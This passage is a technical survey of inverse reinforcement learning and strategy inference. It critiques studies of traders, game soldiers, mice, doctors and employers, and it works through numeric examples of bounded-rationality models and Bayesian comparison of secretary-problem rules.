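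This division into states is coarser than it looks, because "neutral" covers everything within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. If the five variables were independent and normally distributed, all five would be neutral 77% of the time. In real order books the variables are neither, but most of a trader's actions probably still fall in a small number of states, and the rewards for the other states have to come from the prior.

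Yang and colleagues picked the ten accounts with the highest daily volume out of roughly 10,000. They cut each account's activity into 80 two-hour windows, four a day for twenty days, and recovered a reward vector from each window. For every pair of accounts, they trained a support vector machine to tell which account a window came from. These classifiers were right 96.5% of the time with rewards from the Gaussian process algorithm and 60.4% with rewards from the linear method, where guessing would give 50%.

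That is a striking result for real data, but the classifier recognised accounts rather than strategies. Two accounts might run the same program with slightly different settings, and telling them apart would still count as a success. The two morning windows of each day also share an hour, as do the two afternoon windows, and the classifier was trained on a random 60 of the 80 windows. About three quarters of the test windows therefore shared an hour with a training window from the same account. This must have made the task easier, although the linear method still did poorly.

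Yang and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as averages over 100 random splits, but every figure they print matches a multiple of 1/160, which such averages would hardly ever do. The figures look more like counts from a single pass through the 160 windows of each pair. The conclusion also puts the advantage of the Gaussian process at 6%, which doesn't fit 96.5 against 60.4. Again, there is no test of how well a simple table of action frequencies would do.

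For clustering, Yang and colleagues compared the rewards with a rule by Kirilenko and colleagues that classifies accounts by trading volume and holdings. The rule gave only 40% of the ten largest accounts the same label throughout the four weeks. Yang and colleagues had no true labels, so they plotted each account's volume against its end-of-day position and judged by eye that accounts 1, 2 and 5 were "opportunistic" traders and the rest high-frequency traders. The Gaussian process rewards reproduced this division, the linear rewards missed account 5, and the rule missed account 2. In another group of ten accounts, both kinds of reward matched the researchers' visual classification, and the rule differed on one account.

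So the ground truth here is the researchers' own reading of a plot. That reading depends on holdings, which are also one of the five variables in the MDP, so some agreement was likely from the start.

Some windows from high-frequency traders ended up among those from opportunistic traders, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues think this is because traders change their behaviour for short periods. They may be right, but errors in the rewards recovered from two hours of trading would produce the same result.

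### Soldiers under orders

Rucker and colleagues studied a combat game in which they chose the strategies themselves. Two sides, red and blue, each with about a dozen computer-controlled soldiers, fought 36 matches on an open field. Red always assaulted, and blue was instructed to assault in 12 matches, flank in 13 and fall back in 11.

The MDP follows a single blue soldier, who can stay put or step in one of eight directions. The state contains the time and everybody's position and health. All the other soldiers replay their recorded movements, so they don't react if he does something different. His reward depends on six features of his position: how far he is from the nearest and farthest living soldiers on each side, and two measures of the angles between the sides.

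The clusters are more informative than the classifier's overall accuracy. With the number of clusters set to three, 9 of the 11 retreats went into one cluster and 20 of the 25 assaults and flanking moves into another. The third cluster held seven matches and included all three strategies. These were the only matches in which the two sides started very close together, and soldiers in them often died before the game's AI could plan anything.

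An observer without the labels might easily have mistaken this cluster for a separate strategy. The labels also show that, in the remaining 29 matches, the clusters separated retreats from attacks perfectly but didn't separate assaults from flanking at all.

Because red did the same thing in every match, the experiment also avoids a problem that arises when agents respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that different rewards may produce indistinguishable behaviour but lead to very different responses once the other agents change their policies. Suppose one blue commander values distance from the enemy, and another values only survival. Both fall back when red assaults, so their behaviour in those matches doesn't reveal which reward each one has. If red stopped attacking, the first would still keep away, but the second might stay where he was.

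The same caution applies to markets. Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators could use recovered rewards to simulate how trading strategies would interact in a crisis. But their model's transition probabilities come from four weeks of data on one market, and they reflect the strategies everybody else was using at the time.

### Separating the task from the strategy

All of these studies infer one reward function that mixes what the task requires with what is peculiar to one way of doing it. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split it in two. For someone who uses strategy i,

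R_i = R_task + R_strategy,i,

where everyone shares the first term. This brings back the distinction between goal and strategy that disappears when the whole strategy goes into a single reward function.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the split, because one can move any amount from the shared term to every strategy term without changing the sums. A natural solution is to keep the strategy terms as small as possible. Suppose both kinds of traveller on the grid get a reward of 1 at the destination. One kind gets 0.2 on squares near the border and 0 in the middle, and the other kind gets the reverse. Minimising the sum of the squared strategy terms makes the shared term the average of the two reward functions: 1 at the destination and 0.1 everywhere else. The strategy terms are then +0.1 near the border and −0.1 in the middle for the first kind of traveller, with the signs swapped for the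 second.

In this simple version, the split doesn't help k-means, because subtracting the same shared term from every agent's reward vector leaves the distances between the vectors, and therefore the clusters, unchanged. The split is more useful to an observer who wants to know what the task is or to compare agents working on different tasks. Even then, a habit that every agent shares will end up in the task term.

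Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated tasks and on table tennis. The demonstrations came already sorted by strategy, so the method had to explain the strategies but didn't have to recognise them. In *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) instead learn a continuous factor that describes how the demonstrations differ, for instance in where someone places an object. They aim to generate new ways of accomplishing a task, which is a different problem from working out how a particular agent chooses.

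### Strategies that change

An agent may also switch strategies while being observed. In the two-state world from the account of Bayesian inference, suppose an agent goes to B ten times and then to A ten times. A single reward function can only treat A and B as equally good, so it gives this record a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Now suppose the agent has two reward functions, one that almost always takes it to B and one that almost always takes it to A, and switches between them with probability 0.05 after each move. The probability of the record rises to about 1 in 100.

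Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, assumes that the agent has a small number of reward functions, called intentions. One intention is active at each step, and the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The chance of switching depends only on which intention is active now. The algorithm starts with a guess, then repeatedly estimates how probable each intention is at every step and uses those probabilities to re-estimate the rewards and the switching probabilities. The user sets the number of intentions.

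Zhu and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated agent whose intentions they knew. The agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid towards a goal, and each time it runs into a barrier it has a 30% chance of changing its policy. If it is still heading for the goal at the eighth step, it has a 50% chance of giving up and heading back. The inferred probability that the agent had given up matched the true one throughout. An earlier method by Ashwood and colleagues, in which rewards change smoothly, overestimated this probability at the start and underestimated it after the eighth step. The test suits Zhu and colleagues' method because the agent changes its mind suddenly, but these changes depend on barriers and the number of steps taken, which the method's model of switching leaves out.

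The intentions were unknown when the method was applied to real mice. Two groups of ten mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points, and one group had been short of water. For the thirsty group, the algorithm found one intention that led straight to the water and another that led back to the entrance, which Zhu and colleagues named "thirsty" and "tired". For the other group, an intention that kept the mice wandering replaced the water-seeking one. This difference partly supports the method, because the researchers had decided which mice would be thirsty. It doesn't show that any individual mouse switched intentions when the algorithm inferred that it did, or that the mice returning to the entrance were tired.

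The rewards may not have changed. The states record where a mouse is but not whether it has drunk. If they recorded both, a single reward function could make water valuable until the mouse has had enough and the entrance attractive afterwards. The apparent change of intention may therefore be another case of history missing from the states.

Researchers have also begun to look for hidden intentions in people. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies them in repeated public good games, where players decide each round how much to pay into a common pot. These intentions are no easier to verify than those of mice without evidence other than the payments.

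Zhu and colleagues' last experiment does include the mouse's history in the states. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the water moved to the other spout once a mouse had mostly learned where it was. Each state lists the mouse's last three choices and whether each was correct, which makes 4³ = 64 states. Models with longer histories predicted new data less well, because the number of states grows exponentially and there were too few observations for each.

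Their statistical criterion supported either two or three intentions, and they chose three because three made more biological sense. Under "exploitation", a mouse stays with a spout that has just given water and leaves one that hasn't. Under "disengaged", it stays after a success but chooses at random after a failure. Under "exploration", it tends to switch spouts whatever happened last. The mice were right 86% of the time under exploitation, and 64% and 56% of the time under the other two.

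These strategies are recognisable, but the inferred rewards probably did little to help identify them. The method gives every action in every state its own reward, so some reward function can exactly reproduce any set of nonzero choice probabilities under the Boltzmann rule. A model that switches between three tables of choice probabilities, with no rewards, could therefore fit the mice's choices equally well and divide their trials in the same way. The rewards would be useful if they predicted what a mouse does when its surroundings change, for instance when somebody blocks a corridor in the labyrinth, but Zhu and colleagues don't test this.

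## How can limits on the agent's thinking be built into the inference?

In most of the work so far, the rationality parameter β has to represent all of the agent's limits. The Boltzmann rule makes mistakes rarer the more reward they lose, but it treats them as independent, so an agent that errs today is no more likely to make the same mistake tomorrow. Many real mistakes recur because they come from a false belief, a bad habit or a short planning horizon.

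### What a single β can represent

An employer interviews four applicants and uses a cutoff of 3, although the best cutoff is 2. She gets a reward of 1 for hiring the best applicant, and there is no discounting. Each Q-value is then her chance of success if she takes that action and chooses optimally afterwards. For the first applicant, it is 6/24 for hiring and 11/24 for rejecting. For a candidate at position 2, it is 1/2 for hiring and 5/12 for rejecting, and at position 3 it is 3/4 and 1/4. Her only mistake is that she always rejects candidates at position 2, which lowers her chance of success by 1/12 each time.

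If the observer knows the employer's reward and fits β to a long record of her searches, he gets about 9.2. An employer with that β would hire the first applicant 13% of the time, a candidate at position 2 68% of the time and one at position 3 99% of the time. The true figures are 0%, 0% and 100%. No other β would fit much better, because hiring is the better option at position 2 and the Boltzmann rule always gives the better option a probability of at least 50%. The observer therefore concludes that the employer is slightly erratic, when she is perfectly consistent but uses the wrong cutoff.

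An observer can instead infer the agent's rewards, as Qiao and Beling do. He can then fit her choices by assuming that she finds waiting rewarding, but this makes her wrong cutoff look like a preference.

### Learning β from behaviour

When β is a reasonable model, the observer doesn't have to guess its value. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, show how to learn it by Bayes' rule when the utility of each action is known. Their prior belongs to the family

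f(β; u, n) ∝ exp(βu) / (Σ exp(βu_a))ⁿ,

where u_a is the utility of action a and the sum runs over all actions. After each observed choice, the observer adds the utility of the chosen action to u and adds 1 to n. The posterior stays in the same family, so these two numbers are all he needs to store.

In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions worth 0, 2 and 10. The prior has u = −0.1 and n = 0, which gives β a mean of 10. If the agent takes the best action three times, the mean rises to 10.25, and after thirty such choices it is only 10.53. If the agent instead takes each action once, the mean drops to 0.11, and after ten such rounds it is 0.03.

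The two cases differ so much because at β = 1 the agent already picks the best action 99.96% of the time. An observer who sees thirty perfect choices therefore can't tell a β of 5 from a β of 50, and the estimate then comes almost entirely from the prior. So an observer can measure a large amount of irrationality much more precisely than a small one.

β also doesn't capture how often an agent takes each action, because the two stored numbers don't record it. An agent that takes the middle action thirty times collects a total of 60, and so does an agent that takes the best action six times and the worst twenty-four times. The observer ends up with the same posterior for both, although he could predict the first agent's next choice with near certainty and the second one's only roughly. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz accept this, arguing that an outside observer can't see the procedure an agent uses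 or how it breaks down. They therefore treat all of it as noise that produces "non-systematic departures from perfect rationality".

The method also works for agents whose utilities change between a finite number of known situations, with one count for each situation. An MDP with known rewards qualifies, because each state has its own fixed set of Q-values. If the utilities vary continuously, Guo and Gmytrasiewicz know of no such simple update, and the observer has to round the utilities or compute the posterior numerically. If he doesn't know the utilities, he can't separate β from the scale of the rewards.

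### Thinking as a cost

A different approach gives the agent a reason for its mistakes. Suppose it has a default way of acting, π₀, which takes no thought, and that departing from it takes effort. In each state it chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and 1/β is the price of each unit. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't help, so the derivative Q(a) − (1/β)(log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

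π(a) = π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Σ π₀(a′) exp(βQ(a′)).

With a uniform default policy, this has the same form as the Boltzmann rule. In a sequential problem, however, the value of a state becomes (1/β) log Σ π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)), so the agent's Q-values already allow for the effort and mistakes that lie ahead.

A default that isn't uniform can represent systematic mistakes. Suppose the employer with the late cutoff rejects people 99% of the time when she doesn't think, and has β = 20. If we keep the Q-values from before for simplicity, these are the chances that she hires a candidate:

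| Position of the candidate | What she does | Best single β | Default of rejecting, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The small gain from hiring at position 2 isn't worth the effort of overcoming her habit, but the large gain at position 3 is.

The habit looks just like a taste for rejection. Multiplying exp(βQ(a)) by π₀(a) is the same as adding log π₀(a)/β to the Q-value, so an employer with this habit makes the same choices as one with a uniform default who gets an extra reward of (log 99)/20 = 0.23 from each rejection. Raising the reward for a successful hire wouldn't separate them, since it would affect both in the same way. More time to think might separate them. If it doubled β to 40, the employer with the habit would hire at position 2 about 22% of the time, while the one who enjoys rejecting would do so less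 than 1% of the time.

### Flexibility, optimism and tolerance for surprise

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) applies penalties of this kind to three parts of an agent's thinking. The agent can't see the state directly, so it acts on beliefs about the state, which it updates as evidence comes in.

*Flexibility* is how readily the agent departs from its default actions, which is β in the formula above.

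*Optimism* concerns the agent's picture of how the world works. Let p(m) be the probability that a neutral person would give to a model m of the environment, and let K(m) be the value of an action if m is correct. The agent uses

q(m) ∝ p(m) exp(ωK(m)),

where ω is its optimism. For example, if an action is worth 1 under one model and 0 under another, and the two are equally plausible, a neutral agent values the action at 0.5. An agent with ω = 2 gives the favourable model a probability of 0.88. After subtracting the cost of departing from neutral beliefs, it values the action at 0.72. With ω = −2, a pessimist, these numbers become 0.12 and 0.28.

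*Adaptivity*, or tolerance for surprise, is how freely the agent lets evidence change its beliefs. An agent with low tolerance incurs a penalty when its beliefs move away from a default, so it may stop gathering evidence early.

Jarrett and colleagues reverse the usual procedure by fixing the reward, which they treat as the standard the agent ought to meet, and inferring the three limits. The observer computes the agent's beliefs step by step for each trial setting of the parameters, multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, and samples from the posterior. This approach also seems natural for the secretary problem, where employers all want the same thing but differ in how they pursue it.

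The main experiment simulates a doctor. Half of the patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time. The doctor can order another test, for a reward of −1, or announce a diagnosis, for a reward of 10 if it is right and −36 if it is wrong. One positive test raises the probability of illness from 50% to 70%, a second to 84% and a third to 93%. A doctor without biases waits for the third positive test before announcing that the patient is ill.

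Two other simulated doctors stop after the second positive test. One is too optimistic about her tests and so overreacts to them. The other reads the tests correctly but has little tolerance for surprise, so she needs less evidence to stop. From 1,000 simulated trajectories for each, the inference recovered the right bias in both cases. Bayesian IRL, which attributes all behaviour to the reward, estimated that the loss from a wrong diagnosis was 2.7 times the gain from a right one for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second, with uncertainties of about 0.3, when the true ratio was 3.6. These estimates would suggest that neither doctor much minds being wrong, and an observer who sorted doctors by recovered rewards would put the two in the same group.

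The simulated doctors were built from the same model that the observer used to study them. Jarrett and colleagues also analysed real decisions about ordering brain scans for 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They report that clinicians were less optimistic about women, patients over 75 and patients with a genetic risk factor. Their figures are for 1/ω, so a larger number means less optimism. The value was 3.86 for all patients, 921 for women, 2,265 for the over-75s and 602 for those with the risk factor.

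These differences matter less than their size suggests. In their model, a clinician earns 2.5 on becoming more than 90% certain of a patient's condition, whether or not that belief is correct. With a reciprocal of 3.86, a picture of the world in which the reward is 2.5 higher gets 91% more weight than it should. With 602 it gets 0.4% more, and with 2,265 it gets 0.1% more. The clinicians were therefore practically neutral in all three subgroups, even though one number is almost four times another. The inference also works with the logarithm of the parameter, so it could detect optimism or neutrality but not pessimism.

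The results also depend on the researchers' choice of reward, and a different penalty for a scan could have produced different biases. Jarrett and colleagues reasonably call the parameters an "as-if" interpretation of the behaviour, and don't claim to describe what goes on in a clinician's head.

### Agents that don't look far ahead

An agent may know its rewards and the world perfectly and still not search far enough to find the best plan. Suppose one reward is nearby and another is further away. The agent prefers one of them, and it plans either deeply or shallowly. A shallow planner stops searching before it finds the far reward. All four combinations of preference and planning depth are equally likely at first, and the observer then sees the agent take the near reward.

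| Preference | Planning | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| near | deep | near |
| near | shallow | near |
| far | deep | far |
| far | shallow | near |

Three combinations of preference and planning depth fit the choice, and the agent prefers the near reward in two of them, so the probability of that preference is 2/3. An observer who assumes deep planning would put it at 1. More generally, if a fraction d of all agents plan deeply, the probability is 1/(2 − d). It falls to 1/2 when no agents plan deeply, because they all then take the near reward and the choice reveals nothing about preference.

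A suitable β can give the same result after one choice, but not after repeated choices. An observer who assumes that every agent plans deeply but picks the wrong reward a third of the time also arrives at 2/3 after one choice. If the agent then takes the near reward every time, up to ten choices in all, this observer becomes 99.9% sure that it prefers near, because each choice doubles the odds. An observer who allows for shallow planning stays at 2/3, because a shallow planner takes the near reward every time. To learn more, he would have to move the far reward within a shallow planner's reach and see whether the agent changes its choice.

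Tan Zhi-Xuan, Jordyn Mann and colleagues build limited planning into goal recognition in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their agent searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, then searches again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a plan the agent might be following. After each new action, the observer extends the hypothetical plans, gives more weight to those that match what the agent did, and drops the rest.

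Assuming that the agent has a limited planning budget lets an observer make sense of failed plans. Suppose an agent uses its only key on one door and then discovers a second locked door between it and a gem. An observer who assumes optimal planning would rule out that gem as the goal, since nobody who wanted it would have wasted the key. But an agent with a limited budget may not have searched as far as the second door, so the gem could still be its goal. In the researchers' tests, which included puzzles with doors, keys and gems, their method recognised goals from both optimal and failed plans, more accurately and much faster than Bayesian IRL.

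Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas infer the budget itself in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023). They assume that the agent runs an algorithm that can stop after any number of steps k and return its best answer so far. The probability of an action is then

p(a | s, r) = Σ p(k) p_k(a | s, r),

where p_k describes the choices of an agent that stops after k steps, and the observer learns the distribution p(k) from behaviour. This is cheap to compute, because a single long run of the algorithm passes through the answers for all the smaller budgets on the way. They tried the model on routes through mazes, on how people describe things to one another, and on human chess games. It predicted behaviour as well as Boltzmann models or better, and the inferred budgets correlated with the skill of the players. That correlation is useful evidence,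 because the skill ratings provide a check that doesn't come from the model.

An observer can only learn an agent's planning budget when a longer search would change the agent's choice. The secretary problem is poorly suited to this because looking one candidate ahead already gives the optimal policy for any number of applicants, where a candidate is an applicant better than all earlier ones. An employer who plans this way compares the chance that the present candidate is the best with her chance of success if she rejects him and hires the next candidate. With four applicants, she rejects at position 1, where the chances are 1/4 and 11/24, and hires at position 2, where they are 1/2 and 5/12. An employer who doesn't look ahead at all hires the first applicant. Limited planning of this kind therefore can't explain an employer who waits too long, such as the one with a cutoff of 3.

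### Agents with false beliefs

Another possibility is that the agent plans perfectly, but for a world that differs from the real one. The commuter who avoids the bridge may underestimate how often its barrier lifts. If she thinks it lifts with probability p in any given minute, the bridge has a Q-value of

0.81p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

At the true value of p, one half, this is 0.736, just above the ring road's 0.729. At p = 0.4 it is 0.704, so she takes the ring road every day. She would do the same if she knew the true probability but disliked waiting at the barrier by about 0.02 a minute, which would also lower the Q-value to 0.704. We therefore cannot tell the two explanations apart from any record of her ordinary mornings.

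Her choice on an unusual morning could show whether she misjudges the barrier or only dislikes waiting. Suppose that arriving at the office is worth 10 one day instead of 1. If she misjudges the barrier, the Q-values are 7.04 for the bridge and 7.29 for the ring road, so she still takes the ring road. If she only dislikes waiting, the bridge is now worth 7.33 and she should switch to it.

*Inverse rational control* is a method for inferring an agent's beliefs and rewards together. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) test it on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears in each box and vanishes at fixed rates, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. It knows these rules but has the wrong numbers. For example, it thinks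 food appears in the first box with probability 0.20 per step, when the true probability is 0.15.

The observer sees the lights, the food and the actions, but not what the animal believes. He starts with a guess at the animal's parameters, computes how probable each belief is at each moment given its actions, adjusts the parameters to make the record more probable, and repeats. After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true parameters. The remaining errors offset each other. The inferred animal expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original did, which should make it open the boxes more, but it also had a higher penalty for pressing the button. When Wu and colleagues simulated an animal with the inferred parameters, it behaved much like the original. This is the same problem as in the commuter example, but here it led to small errors rather than a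 complete tie.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to smooth movement. In the task, which neuroscientists also use with real animals, a "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the agent must steer to that spot and stop. There are no landmarks, so the agent must track its position from the apparent motion of the ground. The agent may be wrong about how its controls work or how reliable its senses are. Kwon and colleagues call such an agent rational but not optimal, because it does what would be best if its model were true.

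Solving the task separately for every possible set of beliefs would take far too long, so they train one neural network that takes the agent's beliefs and parameters as inputs and returns a nearly optimal action for any combination of them. The observer can then adjust the parameters until the network's actions match those he saw. He can't know what the agent sensed, because the noise arises in its nervous system. He therefore averages over 50 simulations of what it might have sensed.

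With 500 fireflies, each providing about 5 to 15 time steps, the recovered parameters closely matched those of a simulated agent. Kwon and colleagues present this as a check before they turn to real animals, whose true parameters nobody knows. It shows that the data contain enough information to find the right agent within the family of models they consider, but it can't show that real animals belong to that family. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies the same idea to people who follow a moving target on a screen with a mouse. Its method estimates how uncertain someone is about the target's position, how strongly they avoid the effort of moving, how variable their movements are, and how their internal model differs from the true one.

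### Agents that change their minds predictably

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, allows for both false beliefs and a bias about time. Its agents may discount hyperbolically, so a reward r after a delay t is worth r/(1 + kt) to them, where k measures impatience.

Suppose k = 1 and a woman is choosing between a doughnut worth 5 and lunch at a vegetarian café worth 12. The café is five minutes away, and the route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes. When she sets out, the doughnut is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the lunch is worth 12/6 = 2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the lunch only 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. With ordinary discounting, both values would grow by the same factor as she walked, and she would never change her mind.

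An observer who assumes ordinary discounting will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. But if another doughnut shop was two minutes away in the opposite direction, her route is strange for someone who wanted a doughnut all along. An observer who allows for temptation can explain both the route and the doughnut, and still infer that she values the café more.

Evans and colleagues distinguish this *naive* agent from a *sophisticated* one, who foresees that she will give in. Suppose a quiet street leads to the café in six minutes without passing any doughnuts. At the start, lunch by that route is worth 12/7 = 1.71 to her, and a doughnut from the nearer shop is worth 1.67. The route past the other shop is worth only 1.25, because she knows it will end in a doughnut. She therefore takes the quiet street, although it is longer. This detour would be pointless for an unbiased agent, but it gives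 the observer evidence of both her preference and her weakness.

Evans and colleagues also showed people sequences of choices like these and asked them to infer the agent's preferences. Like the model, people took systematic biases into account when explaining the choices. This supports the model as an account of how people judge one another, though it doesn't show that their judgements are correct.

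### Agents that pay for attention

All of these models commit the observer to a particular form of limit. Economists have a test that assumes much less. A *rationally inattentive* agent first decides how closely to look at a situation, where looking more closely costs more, and then acts on what it has seen. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out a test for whether any rewards and any cost of attention could explain an agent's behaviour in this way. (The underlying theorem is due to the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean.)

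The observer needs to know the true state and the agent's action each time, but not what the agent saw. The observer also needs at least two environments with different rewards and the same cost of attention. The agent passes the test if it could not do better in any environment by systematically replacing one action with another, and could not raise its total reward by swapping its ways of paying attention between environments.

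Suppose an inspector passes or scraps machine parts, half of which are faulty. Each correct call is worth 1 to her in one factory and 3 in another. She is right 80% of the time in the first and 60% in the second, so her total expected reward is 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. If she swapped the two levels of attention, her reward would rise to 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0 and the total cost of her attention would stay the same. So no cost of attention can explain her behaviour.

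If the accuracies are swapped, she passes the test. She didn't think the extra 20 points of accuracy worth having in the first factory, so they must cost her at least 0.2, but she did in the second, so they cost at most 0.6. Every value in between explains her choices equally well, and the method returns the whole range.

The example assumes that the observer knows the rewards. If the rewards are completely unknown, a reward that is the same for every state and action satisfies all the inequalities, whatever the agent did, just as r = 0 satisfies those of Ng and Russell. The observer has to exclude such rewards before the test can reject anything. Krishnamurthy also assumes that the observer has seen infinitely many trials and so knows the agent's choice probabilities exactly. The test is therefore better suited to laboratory experiments, where a researcher can set the stakes and repeat the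 task, than to records of a few dozen hiring decisions.

### What a wrong model of the limits costs

Adding limits to the model means the observer has more to infer from the same choices. Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025) examine this in *Beyond Goal Recognition*, using a small game in which an agent wants one of two gems and can reach each by a long safe path or a short path past a monster. A low-ability agent gets past a monster half of the time and a high-ability agent about 90% of the time, so the two may choose different paths to the same gem.

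One observer infers the goal and the ability together. The other two assume that every agent has low ability, or that every agent has high ability. This is the average probability that each of them gave to the correct gem over 1,000 trajectories:

| True ability | Infers ability too | Assumes low ability | Assumes high ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.812 | 0.895 | 0.237 |
| high | 0.498 | 0.296 | 0.638 |

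With the wrong assumption about ability, the observer favours the wrong gem in both cases. Inferring the ability avoids this, but it also loses some accuracy compared with knowing the ability in advance. For the high-ability agent, the observer is left with an even chance between the two gems, although the single most probable combination of goal and ability is the right one. Mantik and colleagues conclude that modelling ability improves goal recognition. Their results support this only when the alternative is to assume the wrong ability. (Their discussion names the other gem as the correct one for the high-ability agent, but they state that all the results they print are for agents who want this one.)

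Mantik and colleagues also infer beliefs, in a game where agents collect wood, grass and iron. Some agents can't tell wood from grass, and the observer soon recognised this. But the observer also became confident about which of the two was valuable to these agents, although their actions should have left that uncertain. Mantik and colleagues trace this to accidental differences between the policies they had trained. An observer that compares an agent with a few exact policies can therefore mistake a quirk of training for a property of the agent.

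In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulate agents with many different biases by changing parts of the equation that defines optimal values, such as how the agent discounts the future or how probable it thinks good outcomes are. They compare observers who know the bias with observers who treat the agent as rational but noisy. The observers who assumed noisy rationality did much worse at inferring the agent's rewards, and sometimes they would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their prior.

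This can happen with the near and far rewards. If the agent prefers the far reward but plans shallowly, the observer who blamed random error gave that preference a probability of 1/2 before seeing any choices and 0.1% after seeing ten.

They also found, more surprisingly, that an irrational agent can reveal more about its rewards than a rational one if the observer knows the bias. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the observer doesn't know whether the far one is worth 2 or 10. A patient agent takes the far reward in both cases, so its choice doesn't help the observer tell which is true. An impatient agent values the far reward at, say, a fifth of its true worth, which is 0.4 or 2. It takes the far reward only if the true worth is 10, so the observer can infer the value from a single choice.

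The advantage depends on what the observer wants to know. If the far reward is worth either 0.5 or 2, the observer can tell which from the patient agent's choice but not from the impatient agent's, because the impatient agent takes the near reward in either case.

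## When is it better to compare candidate strategies directly?

Psychologists and economists usually recognise strategies without inferring any rewards. They list the strategies an agent might be using, calculate how probable each one makes the observed choices, and use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each strategy given those choices. This is easy in the secretary problem, because each strategy already specifies whom to hire.

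Suppose an observer thinks that an employer uses either a cutoff of h = 3 or the rule of rejecting two candidates and hiring the next (ℓ = 2). To allow for mistakes, he assumes that at each candidate she follows her rule with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. He then watches one search in which candidates appear at positions 1, 3 and 5. She rejects the first two and hires the third.

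| Candidate at position | Her choice | Probability under h = 3 | Probability under ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | reject | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | hire | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All three choices | | 0.081 | 0.729 |

If he thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of ℓ = 2. Only position 3 affects the odds, because the rules agree everywhere else. Each disagreement changes the odds by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the error rate. The same search would give odds of 99 to 1 if he expected mistakes 1% of the time, and only 3 to 1 if he expected them 25% of the time.

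Now suppose the candidates appear at positions 1, 2 and 3, and she again rejects, rejects and hires. Both rules prescribe exactly these choices, so the odds would stay at 1 to 1 even after a thousand such searches. The choice of test problems matters at least as much as their number. With applicants in random order, a search separates these two rules only if the second applicant isn't a candidate and a later one is. For N applicants this has probability ½ × (1 − 2/N), or 49% when N is 100. An experimenter can arrange the applicants so that every search separates the rules, but an observer of real employers can't control the order.

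The odds of 9 to 1 also assume that the observer knows the numbers in the rules. Cutoffs of 4 and 5 reproduce all three of her choices just as well as ℓ = 2 does. To compare whole families of rules, the observer averages the probability of the choices over the numbers each family allows. With ten applicants and every cutoff from 1 to 10 equally likely, the average is 0.203 for the cutoff family, compared with 0.196 for candidate counting with ℓ from 0 to 4. The search therefore provides almost no evidence about which of these two kinds of rule she uses. It does count against the rule based on non-candidates, by about 3 to 1 if k is also between 0 and 4. Exactly one non-candidate comes before each of the last two candidates, so no value of k can explain why she rejected one and hired the other.

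### How people search

The three rules come from *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks* (Seale and Rapoport, 1997), in which people faced the classic secretary problem. They tended to stop searching too early. It is less clear whether they improved with practice, since some psychologists cite the experiment as evidence that people learn and others cite it as evidence that they don't.

The same tendency to stop early appears in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* (2006), where subjects earned more money for choosing a better applicant, even if he wasn't the best. The study also compared three behavioural rules. The most successful had several thresholds, like the optimal policy for that problem.

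*Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger experiment, run on a website, with 6,537 players and 48,336 games. Each game had either 7 or 15 boxes containing sums of money. Players opened boxes and won only by stopping at the largest sum. They saw the sums rather than ranks, and the sums came from the same distribution every time, so players could learn what a good sum was. Goldstein and colleagues used Bayesian methods to compare several models of the players' behaviour. The best were threshold models, in which a player stops if the best sum so far is above a minimum that can change from box to box.

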